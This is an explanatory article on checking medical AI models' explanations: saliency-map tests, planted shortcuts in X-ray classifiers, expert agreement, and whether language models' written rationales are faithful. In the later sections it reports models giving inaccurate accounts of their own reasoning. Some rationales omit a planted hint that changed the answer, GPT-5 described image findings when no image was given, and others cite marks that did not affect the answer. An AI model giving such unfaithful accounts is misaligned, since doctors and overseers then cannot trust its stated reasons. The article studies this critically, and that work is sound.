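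This is some of the best evidence that closer agreement with people can improve a model on unfamiliar data, because the team deliberately changed the agreement and measured the effect. The improvement depends on people knowing where to look, and they may not if a new generator leaves traces where people wouldn't notice them. Neither study trained a network to identify people by their faces, so they don't show that the same guidance would have improved the search that produced Francisco Arteaga's name.

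## How often does the comparison miss a fault or raise a false alarm?

An audit that compares a model's reasons with an expert's can miss a model that relies on a shortcut, or raise a false alarm about a model that is sound. The published audits of pneumonia and skin cancer models don't show how often either error happens, because the auditors had no independent list of the shortcuts those models had learned.

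Even a fairly good audit can be wrong about most of the models it flags. In an invented example, 20 of 100 models rely on a shortcut, and the audit flags 70% of those and 30% of the sound ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relies on a shortcut | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Sound | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| All models | 38 | 62 | 100 |

Only 14 of the 38 flagged models (37%) are faulty, so a hospital that rejected all 38 would lose 24 sound ones. Of the 62 models that pass, 6 (about 10%) are faulty, compared with 20% of all models before the audit. These figures depend on how common shortcuts are. If 50 of the 100 models had one, the same audit would flag 35 faulty models and 15 sound ones, so 70% of the flagged models would be faulty.

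Researchers estimate these rates by planting a shortcut in the training data, confirming that the model has learned it, and checking whether an explanation reveals it.

### Maps that barely depend on the model

An explanation can't reveal anything about a model if it would look the same for a different model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested saliency methods for this flaw, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two of the checks. The first replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. The network loses what it has learned, so its saliency maps should change markedly. The second trains a network on randomly assigned labels. That network learns nothing meaningful about the real task, so its maps shouldn't highlight the parts of a picture that matter for it.

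One of the methods that failed still showed the outline of a bird however many layers the researchers randomised. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed, and many produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero for a network whose answers were only guesses. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a model. On a chest X-ray, such a map might trace the heart and ribs, and a radiologist could easily find it plausible.

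Researchers still use the weight check on new designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied it to an image classifier. Passing shows that the map depends on the weights, but this is only a minimum requirement, because the map may still mark the wrong part of the image.

### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in three sets of pictures: hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays, and dog photographs. The shortcut was a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background, and it always appeared with one class, such as children before puberty.

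To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, the researchers added it to pictures that the model had placed in other classes and counted how many the model then reclassified into the linked class. They called a model faulty if it reclassified more than 85% of the pictures, and sound if it reclassified fewer than 10%. They then measured how similar two saliency maps looked, on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high.

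The methods revealed the tag when the auditor knew to look for it. On tagged hand X-rays, the faulty model's maps were compared with an ideal map that marks only the tag. Their similarity scores were 0.65 to 0.67 for three methods and 0.81 for a fourth, Guided Backpropagation. But the sound model's maps also scored 0.46 to 0.61, although that model didn't use the tag. A conspicuous object can light up in a map just because it is there, which would lead an auditor to reject a sound model. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even to someone looking for it.

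An auditor who suspects nothing may examine only pictures without a tag. For these, Guided Backpropagation gave similar maps for the faulty and the sound model (0.75), so the fault was nearly invisible. The other three methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39, which by the paper's own scale means that the two models' maps differed quite a lot. Those maps may therefore have contained some trace of the fault, but a real auditor has no sound version of the model to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) supports this reading, because it found that explanations often contain substantial information about a planted shortcut in a form that people can't perceive.

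The 2022 team also tested the concept-based method TCAV. It raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, and it detected the tag and the stripes when the auditor had listed them as concepts. When the list contained only clinical concepts, the faulty model's scores did not differ significantly from the sound model's.

Finally, the team asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts and told the others nothing. The median answers were:

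| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had a warning and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations were ineffective for people without a warning. That is fair if the aim is to stop a faulty model, since a rating of 3 is neutral. Still, unwarned people who saw saliency maps or TCAV scores rated the faulty model a point below the sound one, while people who saw no explanation rated the two the same. The participants were looking at images of dogs, and a radiologist might notice a hospital tag sooner than these participants noticed a stripe.

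### A better result on chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, got more encouraging results. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart and added an artefact to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the X-rays showing the condition. The artefact was a hospital tag in the lower left corner, a set of bright vertical lines, or a slanting obstruction across the bottom of the image. The test images contained the artefact in the same proportion, so a network could score higher by relying on it. The AUC rose with the share of altered images and was almost perfect at 100%.

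The team compared six ways of explaining the answer. Five were post-hoc methods applied to a standard network:

- Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM, which both use gradients;
- Gifsplanation, which generates counterfactual images;
- SHAP, and a related method, LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case.

The sixth was Attri-Net, a network that draws a map for each disease and then calculates its answer from those maps with a simple formula. Sun and colleagues also developed Attri-Net, which is a reason to want an independent comparison. They scored each method by how much of the artefact its map picked out:

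sensitivity = artefact pixels in the brightest 10% of the map ÷ all artefact pixels

They also measured whether the map changed when adding the artefact changed the model's answer. Attri-Net and SHAP did best on the two measures together. SHAP was very good at exposing the tag but did poorly on the lines, probably because it scores whole patches of the image, and a small tag often fits inside one patch. Guided Backpropagation's sensitivity was about the same whether or not the model used the artefact. This fits the 2022 results, in which Guided Backpropagation was the best at marking a known tag and also the most prone to false alarms. A method that highlights every tag will include the ones the model uses, but the auditor can't tell which ones those are.

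The experiment made detection easier by scoring only images in which the artefact changed the model's answer, and by using the artefact's known position to score them. No radiologist looked at the maps, though Sun and colleagues intend to test people and regard that as the ultimate assessment. Their results show that SHAP and Attri-Net can highlight the artefact, but not that anyone would notice it.

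In *Attri-Net* (2024), the planted tag "CXR-ROOM1" was legible in the model's summary picture for enlarged hearts. Nobody had linked the tag to fluid in the lungs, but it also appeared faintly in the summary picture for that diagnosis, probably because the two conditions often occur together. A summary picture is useful because, as *ExSum* (2022) points out, the claim that a model relies on a watermark is about its general behaviour, not one image.

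*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) argues for methods that can locate shortcuts that people can't see. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that medical data are scarce and costly, so a single shortcut can dominate training when too few patients lack it. An auditor then also has few cases that could reveal the fault. Expert time is limited too, and *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) reports that correcting such faults often takes substantial labelling by specialists. It proposes automating part of that work.

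### How closely saliency maps match radiologists' outlines

Even for real diseases, saliency maps often mark the wrong place. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten findings in chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew their own so the team could compare the maps' errors with ordinary differences between radiologists. Harvard Medical School titled its article on the study *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*.

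Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap with the reference outlines was about a quarter lower than the second group of radiologists'. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. In the preprint, the gap for lung lesions was 76%.

A poor match does not prove that the model reasoned badly. In the preprint, the network was excellent at detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969. But the overlap between its maps and the devices' outlines was only 0.163, and the brightest point of the map fell on a device in only 36% of cases. The network may have relied on the devices even though the coarse map failed to trace them. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know whether the model or the saliency method is to blame. An audit that flagged every model with low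 overlap would probably raise a false alarm here.

A good match doesn't prove that the model reasoned soundly either. The heart is near the middle of almost every chest X-ray, so a map that always highlighted the middle would overlap well with a radiologist's outline of an enlarged heart. A model that recognised only the chest drain beside a collapsed lung could also highlight the right place. The overlap would fall only for patients who had a drain without a collapsed lung or a collapsed lung without a drain, and Saporta's team measured overlap only where the model's diagnosis was correct.

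A map's tidy appearance does not show that it is accurate either. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* tested how well a model could classify a chest X-ray from only the parts that a map ranked highest. Grad-CAM's maps looked more focused than most, but they scored 0.594, compared with 0.683 for parts chosen at random. The paper advises caution about this test because its results contradict the visual impression, but it is at least as reasonable to conclude that the visual impression is unreliable.

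### When the model is right to differ

An auditor also raises a false alarm when the model has learned something true that the experts don't know. Doctors grade knee arthritis by the damage visible on an X-ray, but some patients, including many Black patients, report more pain than their grade suggests. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021), Pierson, Cutler and colleagues trained a network to predict from X-rays the pain patients reported, rather than the radiologist's grade. Its predictions accounted for more of the racial gap in pain than the grades did, so the X-rays contained signs of pain that the grading system leaves out. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* singles out the study because the team built the algorithm specifically to remedy a health disparity.

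A comparison with the grading criteria would have counted those signs as mismatches. If a hospital had rejected the model for that reason, its patients would not have benefited from the discovery. The evidence for the model came from patients' own reports of pain, which did not depend on any radiologist's opinion.

Networks can also find a real signal that may be harmful to use. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists generally believe to be almost impossible. On chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98. The team then tried to find out how the networks did it:

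- Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the diagnoses on file gave at most 0.61.
- Age, sex, disease and build together gave about 0.65.
- A single ninth of the image was usually almost as good as the whole.
- Networks still succeeded after filtering had left images that the team's radiologists could not recognise as X-rays.
- Covering the regions that saliency maps had highlighted lowered the AUC, but it stayed at 0.67 or above.

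An auditor would not have found this from an outline, a list of concepts or a saliency map. An external accuracy test might not reveal it either, because the signal persisted across hospitals.

A network trained to diagnose disease could use race to reproduce unequal treatment. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier research in which chest X-ray models wrongly classified Black and female patients as healthy more often than other patients, but they acknowledge that they did not establish any new disparity. Their experiments showed that networks can recognise race, not that a diagnostic model relies on it, so their statement that models "appear to make use of this capability" goes further than their evidence.

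Models' ability to predict race also varies with the type of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound videos, found that networks predicted age and sex well at other institutions but did much worse on race. Their limited success on race seemed to come from other characteristics that differ between racial groups. However, *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

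The knee signal and the race signal are both real and invisible to radiologists, so a comparison with experts can't separate them. They differ in their effect on patients. A doctor who learns that a knee is more painful than it looks can treat the pain, but when a model misses more disease in Black patients, more of them go untreated. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) finds that researchers often call a correlation "spurious" for reasons other than the absence of a causal link. Race in X-rays is a good example, since the objection to using it would stand even if it improved average accuracy.

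The two cases may overlap. If Black patients report more knee pain, a network could improve its predictions of pain by recognising race. To rule that out, a researcher has to check that the network also predicts pain when tested on Black patients and white patients separately.

### Experts who disagree with each other

An audit's result can also depend on which expert takes part. In Saporta's preprint, Grad-CAM matched the reference outlines better than the second group of radiologists did for two findings, partial lung collapse and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid). The radiologists probably disagreed about where these hazy areas end. If an auditor had used one radiologist's outlines as the standard, another radiologist might have failed the test given to the model.

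Researchers therefore measure how much experts agree beyond what chance would produce, often with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two radiologists each mark 20% of X-rays as containing a suspicious object, and they agree on 80% of the images. If they each marked 20% at random, they would still agree on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

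*Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) used a version of this statistic. Its image generator suggested features that might mislead a model, such as catheters, and three radiologists then checked for them in 303 real X-rays. Asking several experts takes longer, but it shows whether the model's mismatch is with the profession or only with one doctor.

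### What to check before acting on a mismatch

A mismatch is a reason to run tests, and the first should establish whether the model uses the feature. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) gives an example from radiologists' notes. Its method suggested that a classifier linked the phrase "chest examination" with healthy patients, so the researchers added the phrase to every note. The classifier then found 2.2% fewer of the notes that described disease, or missed roughly 20 more in every 1,000. This confirmed that the phrase affected the classifier's decisions. The average effect was small, but it could still be serious in a particular case. The classifier labelled one sentence as healthy although it explicitly mentioned signs of disease. *Mask of Truth* runs an equivalent test on images by covering parts of chest X-rays and photographs of the retina.

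If the feature is hard to remove, the auditor can test whether the explanation predicts the model's answers. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) proposes writing the explanation as an instruction, such as "score this patch higher if the cells are crowded". A second model that can read text and images follows the instruction to score new patches. If those scores don't track the original model's output, the explanation is wrong or incomplete and isn't a sound reason to change the original model.

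The auditor then needs to know whether using the feature harms patients. Testing this requires cases where only the feature or only the disease is present, and an outcome that doesn't come from the same experts, such as a biopsy, a later diagnosis or the patient's own report. The auditor should break down the results by race, sex and age, as Gichoya and colleagues recommend, because a feature can improve accuracy overall and worsen it for one group.

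In the invented example, suppose these follow-up tests confirm a fault in 13 of the 14 faulty models that were flagged, and wrongly report a fault in 2 of the 24 sound ones. The hospital would then reject 15 models instead of 38, and 13 of the 15 (87%) would be faulty. The tests would not find the 6 faulty models that the audit had passed, because those models showed no mismatch to follow up.

If the results show that the model doesn't use the feature, the explanation was wrong and the model can stay as it is. If the model uses the feature and does worse where the feature is misleading, the developer should repair the model. Until then, the hospital should stop using it for the affected patients. If the model uses the feature and independent outcomes support its predictions in every group, as they might for a knee model, the experts' checklist needs correcting.

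## Can a language model's stated reasons be checked against an expert's?

A language model can answer a medical question and give its reasons in prose like a doctor's. Researchers call this written account a rationale. A radiologist who reads "there is fluid at the base of the right lung" can compare it directly with her own report, which is much easier than first having to interpret a saliency map or name an internal feature. But a rationale that reads well may still be unfaithful to how the model reached its answer.

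A language model writes its reasons the same way it writes everything else, by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a word from all the text so far. Reasons written before the answer can therefore influence it, but they may not, because the question alone may be enough to determine the answer. Reasons written after the answer can't have influenced it.

An expert can judge whether a rationale is correct by reading it. Finding out whether it is faithful takes an experiment.

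### Right answers with faulty reasons

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, had physicians grade a model's rationales as well as its answers. They gave GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images and text, 207 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s weekly image quiz. The model had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to one of five answers. Nine physicians from different specialties, who could consult the journal's explanations, marked each part correct, partially correct or incorrect.

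GPT-4V chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for physicians who could not look anything up. But at least one part of the rationale was flawed in 35.5% of its right answers, or about 60 of 169. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of the right answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, photographed from different angles, came from the same disease.

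The 35.5% is a rough figure because it relies on one physician's grading of each rationale. When a second physician graded the rationales for 34 questions, agreement between the two (kappa) was 0.47 for the image descriptions and 0.70 for the reasoning. Physicians who answered more questions correctly tended to find more flaws, so the weaker ones may have missed some. Jin and colleagues did not grade physicians' own rationales, and doctors too can reach the right diagnosis through a bad argument. The model is also old, since the team collected its answers in October 2023 and March 2024.

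Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, still found a "surprising lack of studies" of how medical language models reason, as opposed to how often they are right. One later study had physicians grade rationales step by step. Zhu, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Clinically Explainable AI for Medical Diagnosis*, built DeepMedix-R1, a chest X-ray model whose rationales point to a region of the image at each step. Four physicians, working in two groups, compared its rationales for 210 cases with those of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general model from which the team had developed it:

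| What the physicians judged | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DeepMedix-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps relevant to the correct answer | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Steps that correctly described the X-ray | 75.3% | 75.0% |
| Rationales with no important step missing | 77.3% | 85.9% |
| Cases in which they preferred this model's rationale | 25.8% | 74.2% |

The physicians preferred DeepMedix-R1's rationales about three times out of four, although its steps were wrong as often as those of the model it was compared with. If a rationale has three steps, each with an independent 75% chance of being correct, all three will be correct only about 42% of the time. The study does not report how many right answers came with a faulty step, so its results can't be compared directly with the 35.5% for GPT-4V. Judgements of completeness also differed greatly between the two groups, with one considering 62% of Qwen's rationales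 complete and the other 92%.

The way Zhu and colleagues trained DeepMedix-R1 may explain why its rationales were more appealing but no more accurate. To get examples of good reasoning, they gave another model, GPT-4.1, a set of X-rays with the correct answers and had it write reasoning to match. They kept 3,900 of these examples. In the last stage of training, they rewarded DeepMedix-R1 for correct answers, for the right format and for mentioning image coordinates. They penalized coordinates outside the image, but the reward did not depend on whether the region showed what the rationale claimed.

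Physicians may mistake a model's argument for a colleague's. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) presents Dr. CaBot, a system in which a language model searches the medical literature and writes a differential diagnosis, a reasoned list of the diseases that could explain a case. Five physicians read 62 of these texts about 31 published cases, half written by CaBot and half by the experts who originally discussed the cases. The physicians identified the source correctly only 16 times, about half as often as they would have by guessing. They also rated CaBot's texts higher for overall quality, justification, citations and engagement. One praised a CaBot text for its "Human speech patterns, well reasoned, very relevant to history".

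CaBot is right less often than this might suggest. Buckley and colleagues also tested a version based on GPT-5.4 on the referral letters of 72 patients whom other doctors had failed to diagnose. It ranked the specialists' working diagnosis first for 35 of them, but for only six in a set of 26 cases whose letters did not mention the diagnosis. If CaBot argues equally well for its right and wrong diagnoses, the quality of its argument won't help a doctor tell them apart.

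Expert grading is slow, so researchers are looking for ways to standardise or automate it. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* points out that a model can reach the right diagnosis without citing any guideline or considering the alternatives, which a count of right answers would not show. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) offers a grading scheme. Any grader, human or automated, can mark only the reasoning that the model writes down.

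### Changing the question to see whether the reasoning holds

If a rationale says that a rash led to the diagnosis, the answer should change when somebody removes or replaces the picture of the rash. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, ran several tests of this kind on six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. These are the results for GPT-5 on questions from the same image quiz, where guessing scores 20%:

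| Change to the question | Number of questions | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the image | 743 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Remove the image from questions that clinicians agreed require it | 175 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| With the image still missing, shuffle the answer options | 175 | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| With the image still missing, replace all four wrong options with irrelevant ones | 175 | 37.7% | 20.0% |
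| Swap the image for one that fits a different option | 40 | 83.3% | 51.7% |

Some of these 175 questions contain little more than "What is the diagnosis?", yet GPT-5 got 37.7% of the 175 right without the image. It may have seen some of the questions during training, since many are public, or it may have learned which answers tend to be correct when they appear with particular wrong options. The fourth test, which replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones, supports the second explanation. Irrelevant options should make the right answer easier to spot, and GPT-5's score with the image rose from 66.3% to 90.9%. Without the image, its score fell to the level of guessing.

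A model that guesses well without the image may still use the image when it has one. The prompt asked only for an option, so guessing was reasonable. GPT-4o mostly refused to answer without the image and scored 3.4%, although a doctor would probably think better of the refusals than of lucky guesses.

In the last test, the right answer changes along with the image. If a photograph showed shingles and "eczema" was one of the wrong options, the researchers would substitute a photograph of eczema, leave the text alone and count "eczema" as correct. GPT-5's score dropped to 51.7%, which Gu and colleagues interpret as a sign that models rely on learned links between images and answers. But a model that had only memorised the original answers would score close to zero, so GPT-5 evidently used the new picture in many cases. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder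 to read.

A simpler test changes one option. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". In their example, the correct response to a patient's problem was "Reassurance". Anyone who knows that the patient needs only reassurance can still reject the remaining options and choose the new one. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 questions. The researchers asked every model to reason step by step:

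| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The original version only requires a model to recognise one right answer, while the altered version requires confidence that every other option is wrong. Bedi and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they argue that a model that truly reasons should score the same on both because the medicine hasn't changed. Medical students might well do worse on the altered version too, but no people took the test. The drops for the weaker models are still too large to dismiss. The two models built for step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the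 least, so newer reasoning models may also do better than the models at the bottom of the table.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, looked for clues in the wording of the questions. They audited 7,706 questions with images from six datasets and ran 13 versions of openly available models on them. The models averaged 62.6% when shown everything, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the answer options. The options alone can reveal the answer because exam writers tend to make the correct one longer and more precise. For example, if the options were "pneumonia", "asthma", "heart failure" and "a blood clot in the lower branch of the right pulmonary artery", a student who knows no medicine would choose the last.

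The team had GPT-5.4 rewrite the options to remove such clues while keeping the correct answer the same, and then tested 17 versions of models, including some of GPT-5.4:

| Clue removed | Question pairs | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The correct option is noticeably longer or more specific | 306 | −6.6 |
| Only the correct option specifies a location, direction or range | 101 | −4.8 |
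| Wrong options contain giveaway words such as "always" or "never" | 101 | −3.5 |

Rewriting a question might make it harder, so Wang and colleagues also checked which wrong answers the models switched to. After the length edits, the models chose the rewritten wrong options 9.5 percentage points more often and the unchanged wrong options 2.9 points less often. If the questions had only become harder, the errors would probably have spread more evenly, although the new wording could also have made the rewritten options more medically plausible.

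The team then assembled 1,000 questions with fewer clues. On these, accuracy was 5.2% without the image and only 26.6% with all the material provided. In a sample of 70 errors, the team attributed 29 mainly to problems with the question or its data, more than to any other single cause, so the low scores are not all due to poor reasoning. The team used GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model in the study, only to help create and judge material, so these scores don't measure how well it would answer the questions.

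### Comparing how models and experts change their minds

Much of a doctor's work is adjusting how strongly they suspect a diagnosis as new results come in. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* describes the script concordance test, which medical schools use to assess this skill. The student reads a short case and a hypothesis, receives one new piece of information, and rates how it affects the hypothesis. Exam questions usually have one right answer, but here the mark depends on how well the student's rating agrees with those of a panel of experts. The test is named after the theory that experienced doctors carry a mental outline, or script, of how each disease usually presents.

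In an invented example, a woman has become suddenly short of breath and the hypothesis is a blood clot in the lung. The new information is that she got off a 12-hour flight yesterday. The scale runs from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). Of ten experts, six choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0. The usual way to score an answer is:

credit = number of experts who chose this rating ÷ number who chose the most popular rating

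A student gets full credit for choosing +1, half credit for +2, a sixth for 0, and none for a negative rating. The scoring therefore allows for disagreement among experts, unlike a comparison with one radiologist's outline.

*ER-Reason* (2025) adapts the test for language models, using cases from an emergency department. At each stage, physicians receive a new laboratory result, scan or examination finding and rate how it affects five competing diagnoses. Because each case presents its findings in sequence, the test shows how a model revises its view over a whole visit. The physicians did not always agree, and the paper treats their level of agreement as essential to interpreting a model's score.

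Tests like this could also help to check rationales. If a model writes that the flight was decisive but gives it a rating of 0, one of the two statements is wrong. But the rating is also only the model's own report of its judgement. A stricter test would ask the model for the probability of a clot with and without the flight in the notes, and check whether the difference matches the importance given to the flight in the rationale.

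Buckley and colleagues revealed 377 published cases to models one event at a time. Between the first and fifth events, diagnostic accuracy rose by 28 percentage points for o3 and 15 for GPT-4o, so both models used the new information. When the researchers left out important normal findings, such as the absence of swollen lymph nodes, the models' first-choice accuracy fell by about 2–3% on average. Doctors order tests partly to rule diseases out, but the small drop may mean that the models made little use of negative results. It may also mean that the abnormal findings were usually enough for a diagnosis.

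Models seem weaker in the early stages of a case. A study of 21 models by Rao and colleagues, which Technology Networks reported in 2026, found that all of them reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the relevant information. But they did consistently poorly at earlier steps, such as listing possible diagnoses to test. A hospital that judged these models by their final answers would overestimate how useful they are to a doctor who has just met the patient.

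Models' answers can also be compared with experts' when there is no settled right answer. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* put questions about early breast cancer to several models and compared their answers with the votes of an international expert panel. The models' first choices matched the panel's 54% to 64% of the time, and agreement rose to between 77% and 89% when a match with either of the top two choices counted. These figures cover only the choice of treatment, so a model could agree with the panel for reasons that no panel member would accept.

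### Do the written reasons show what drove the answer?

A rationale can be medically sound and still omit whatever actually produced the answer. Researchers can test this by planting a hint. Suppose a model answers B to a question, and a researcher asks again after adding "A professor of medicine thinks the answer is C". If the model now answers C, and does so consistently over repeated runs, the hint almost certainly caused the change. A rationale that argues for C from the patient's symptoms and never mentions the professor is then unfaithful, however good its medicine. Over many questions, the researcher can calculate:

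disclosure rate = rationales that mention the hint ÷ answers that the hint changed

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) is the best-known experiment with hints. Collins, Berke and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Medical Model Synthesis Architectures* as evidence that models do not always describe their reasoning accurately. They add that current language models leave no record that a doctor could use to verify how different factors contributed to a decision. Hint experiments show that a rationale can omit an important cause, but a planted hint is an unusual kind of cause. A model that does not mention a planted hint, such as a professor's opinion, might still report accurately that a high fever influenced its answer.

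The *MedQA-MM* study provides some evidence of the opposite error, in which a rationale cites something that made no difference to the answer. Wang and colleagues took 200 images with arrows, circles or similar marks that pointed towards the answer, and removed the marks with an image editor. GPT-5.4 judged which of the original rationales had used the marks. Of the runs whose rationale used a mark, only 14.3% went from a right answer to a wrong one after its removal for GPT-5.4-mini, and 13.4% for a mid-sized Qwen3.5 model. In the other runs, the answer either stayed right or had been wrong in the first place. A rationale's mention of an arrow is therefore weak evidence that the answer depended on it. This measure doesn't capture marks that influenced an answer without appearing in the rationale, which a hint experiment would detect.

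The clearest examples of unfaithful reasons come from the questions without images. In some of these, GPT-5 chose the right answer and then, when Gu and colleagues asked it to explain, described visual findings. Those findings can't have been its reason, because there was no image. The researchers present these cases as examples and don't say how often they occurred. GPT-5 also gave its explanations after answering, so they couldn't have influenced the answers.

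Reasons that a model gives before its answer seem to have some influence on the answer, though not always a good one. On about 100 questions from two datasets, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the accuracy of every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. When a model misread the image at the start, its reasoning often amplified the mistake. A doctor who spots an error in the first step of a rationale therefore has good reason to distrust the answer, but finding no error is a much weaker reason to trust it.

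### Reasons that a computer can run

Collins and colleagues propose that the language model write a short program instead of giving a diagnosis and explaining it. The program sets out the possible diseases, how common each one is, and how likely each is to cause a given symptom. A standard statistical procedure then runs the program to calculate the diagnosis. As with an additive model, the doctor can read the rule that produces the answer.

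One of their programs concerns Sean, a teenager with chest pain and a clicking noise in his chest. If Sean is also an athlete, the program's numbers for the noise are:

| Possible cause | Starting weight | Chance that it produces the noise | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sports injury | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Something else | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Heart attack | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |

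The probability of each cause is its product divided by the total, about 0.03. Given only the noise, the probability of a sports injury is 67%, and that of a collapsed lung rises from 5% to 30%. A doctor who thinks 0.9 is too high can change it and run the program again, which she can't do with a paragraph of prose.

The system is only a demonstration. The team tested it with Llama 3.3 70B on four invented descriptions of Sean. The model generated 20 programs for each description, of which between 8 and 15 worked. A physician on the team thought the probability of a heart attack was much too high for two of the four descriptions. The program also doesn't explain why the language model wrote 0.9 instead of 0.5. But the number is a medical claim that an expert can check against published studies, and she no longer has to guess whether it affected the answer.

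### Applying these tests to police files

These studies all used medical material, so their figures don't apply to police reports or legal arguments, but their methods could. Suppose a language model summarises a burglary file, names a likely suspect and cites a witness who described a scar. An investigator could delete the scar from the witness statement and run the model again. If it still names the same man, the scar was not essential, and she should look for what was, perhaps by deleting his earlier convictions or replacing his name with one that suggests a different ethnic background.

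A lawyer can also check a model's legal argument by looking up its sources, which quickly shows whether a cited case exists and supports the point. This tests whether the argument is correct, but the model might have reached the same conclusion without the case. To find out, the lawyer would have to run the model on altered versions of the file, and a defence lawyer would need a working copy of the model to do that.

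## Do explanations help clinicians and police officers catch wrong answers?

Doctors and detectives rarely have time for such tests. They usually have only the model's answer, perhaps with some reasons, and must decide whether to accept it. The FDA's exemption for decision support software and the EU's rules on human oversight are both based on the assumption that reasons will help people notice a wrong answer.

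Researchers can test whether explanations help people catch errors by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong, with and without an explanation. If explanations help, people who receive them should reject more of the wrong advice. Average accuracy can't show this on its own, because the advice in these experiments is usually right. An explanation that makes people follow advice more often, whether right or wrong, will also raise the average.

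### A model that the researchers biased on purpose

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023). The participants read about real patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden and dangerous breathing problem. They saw each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

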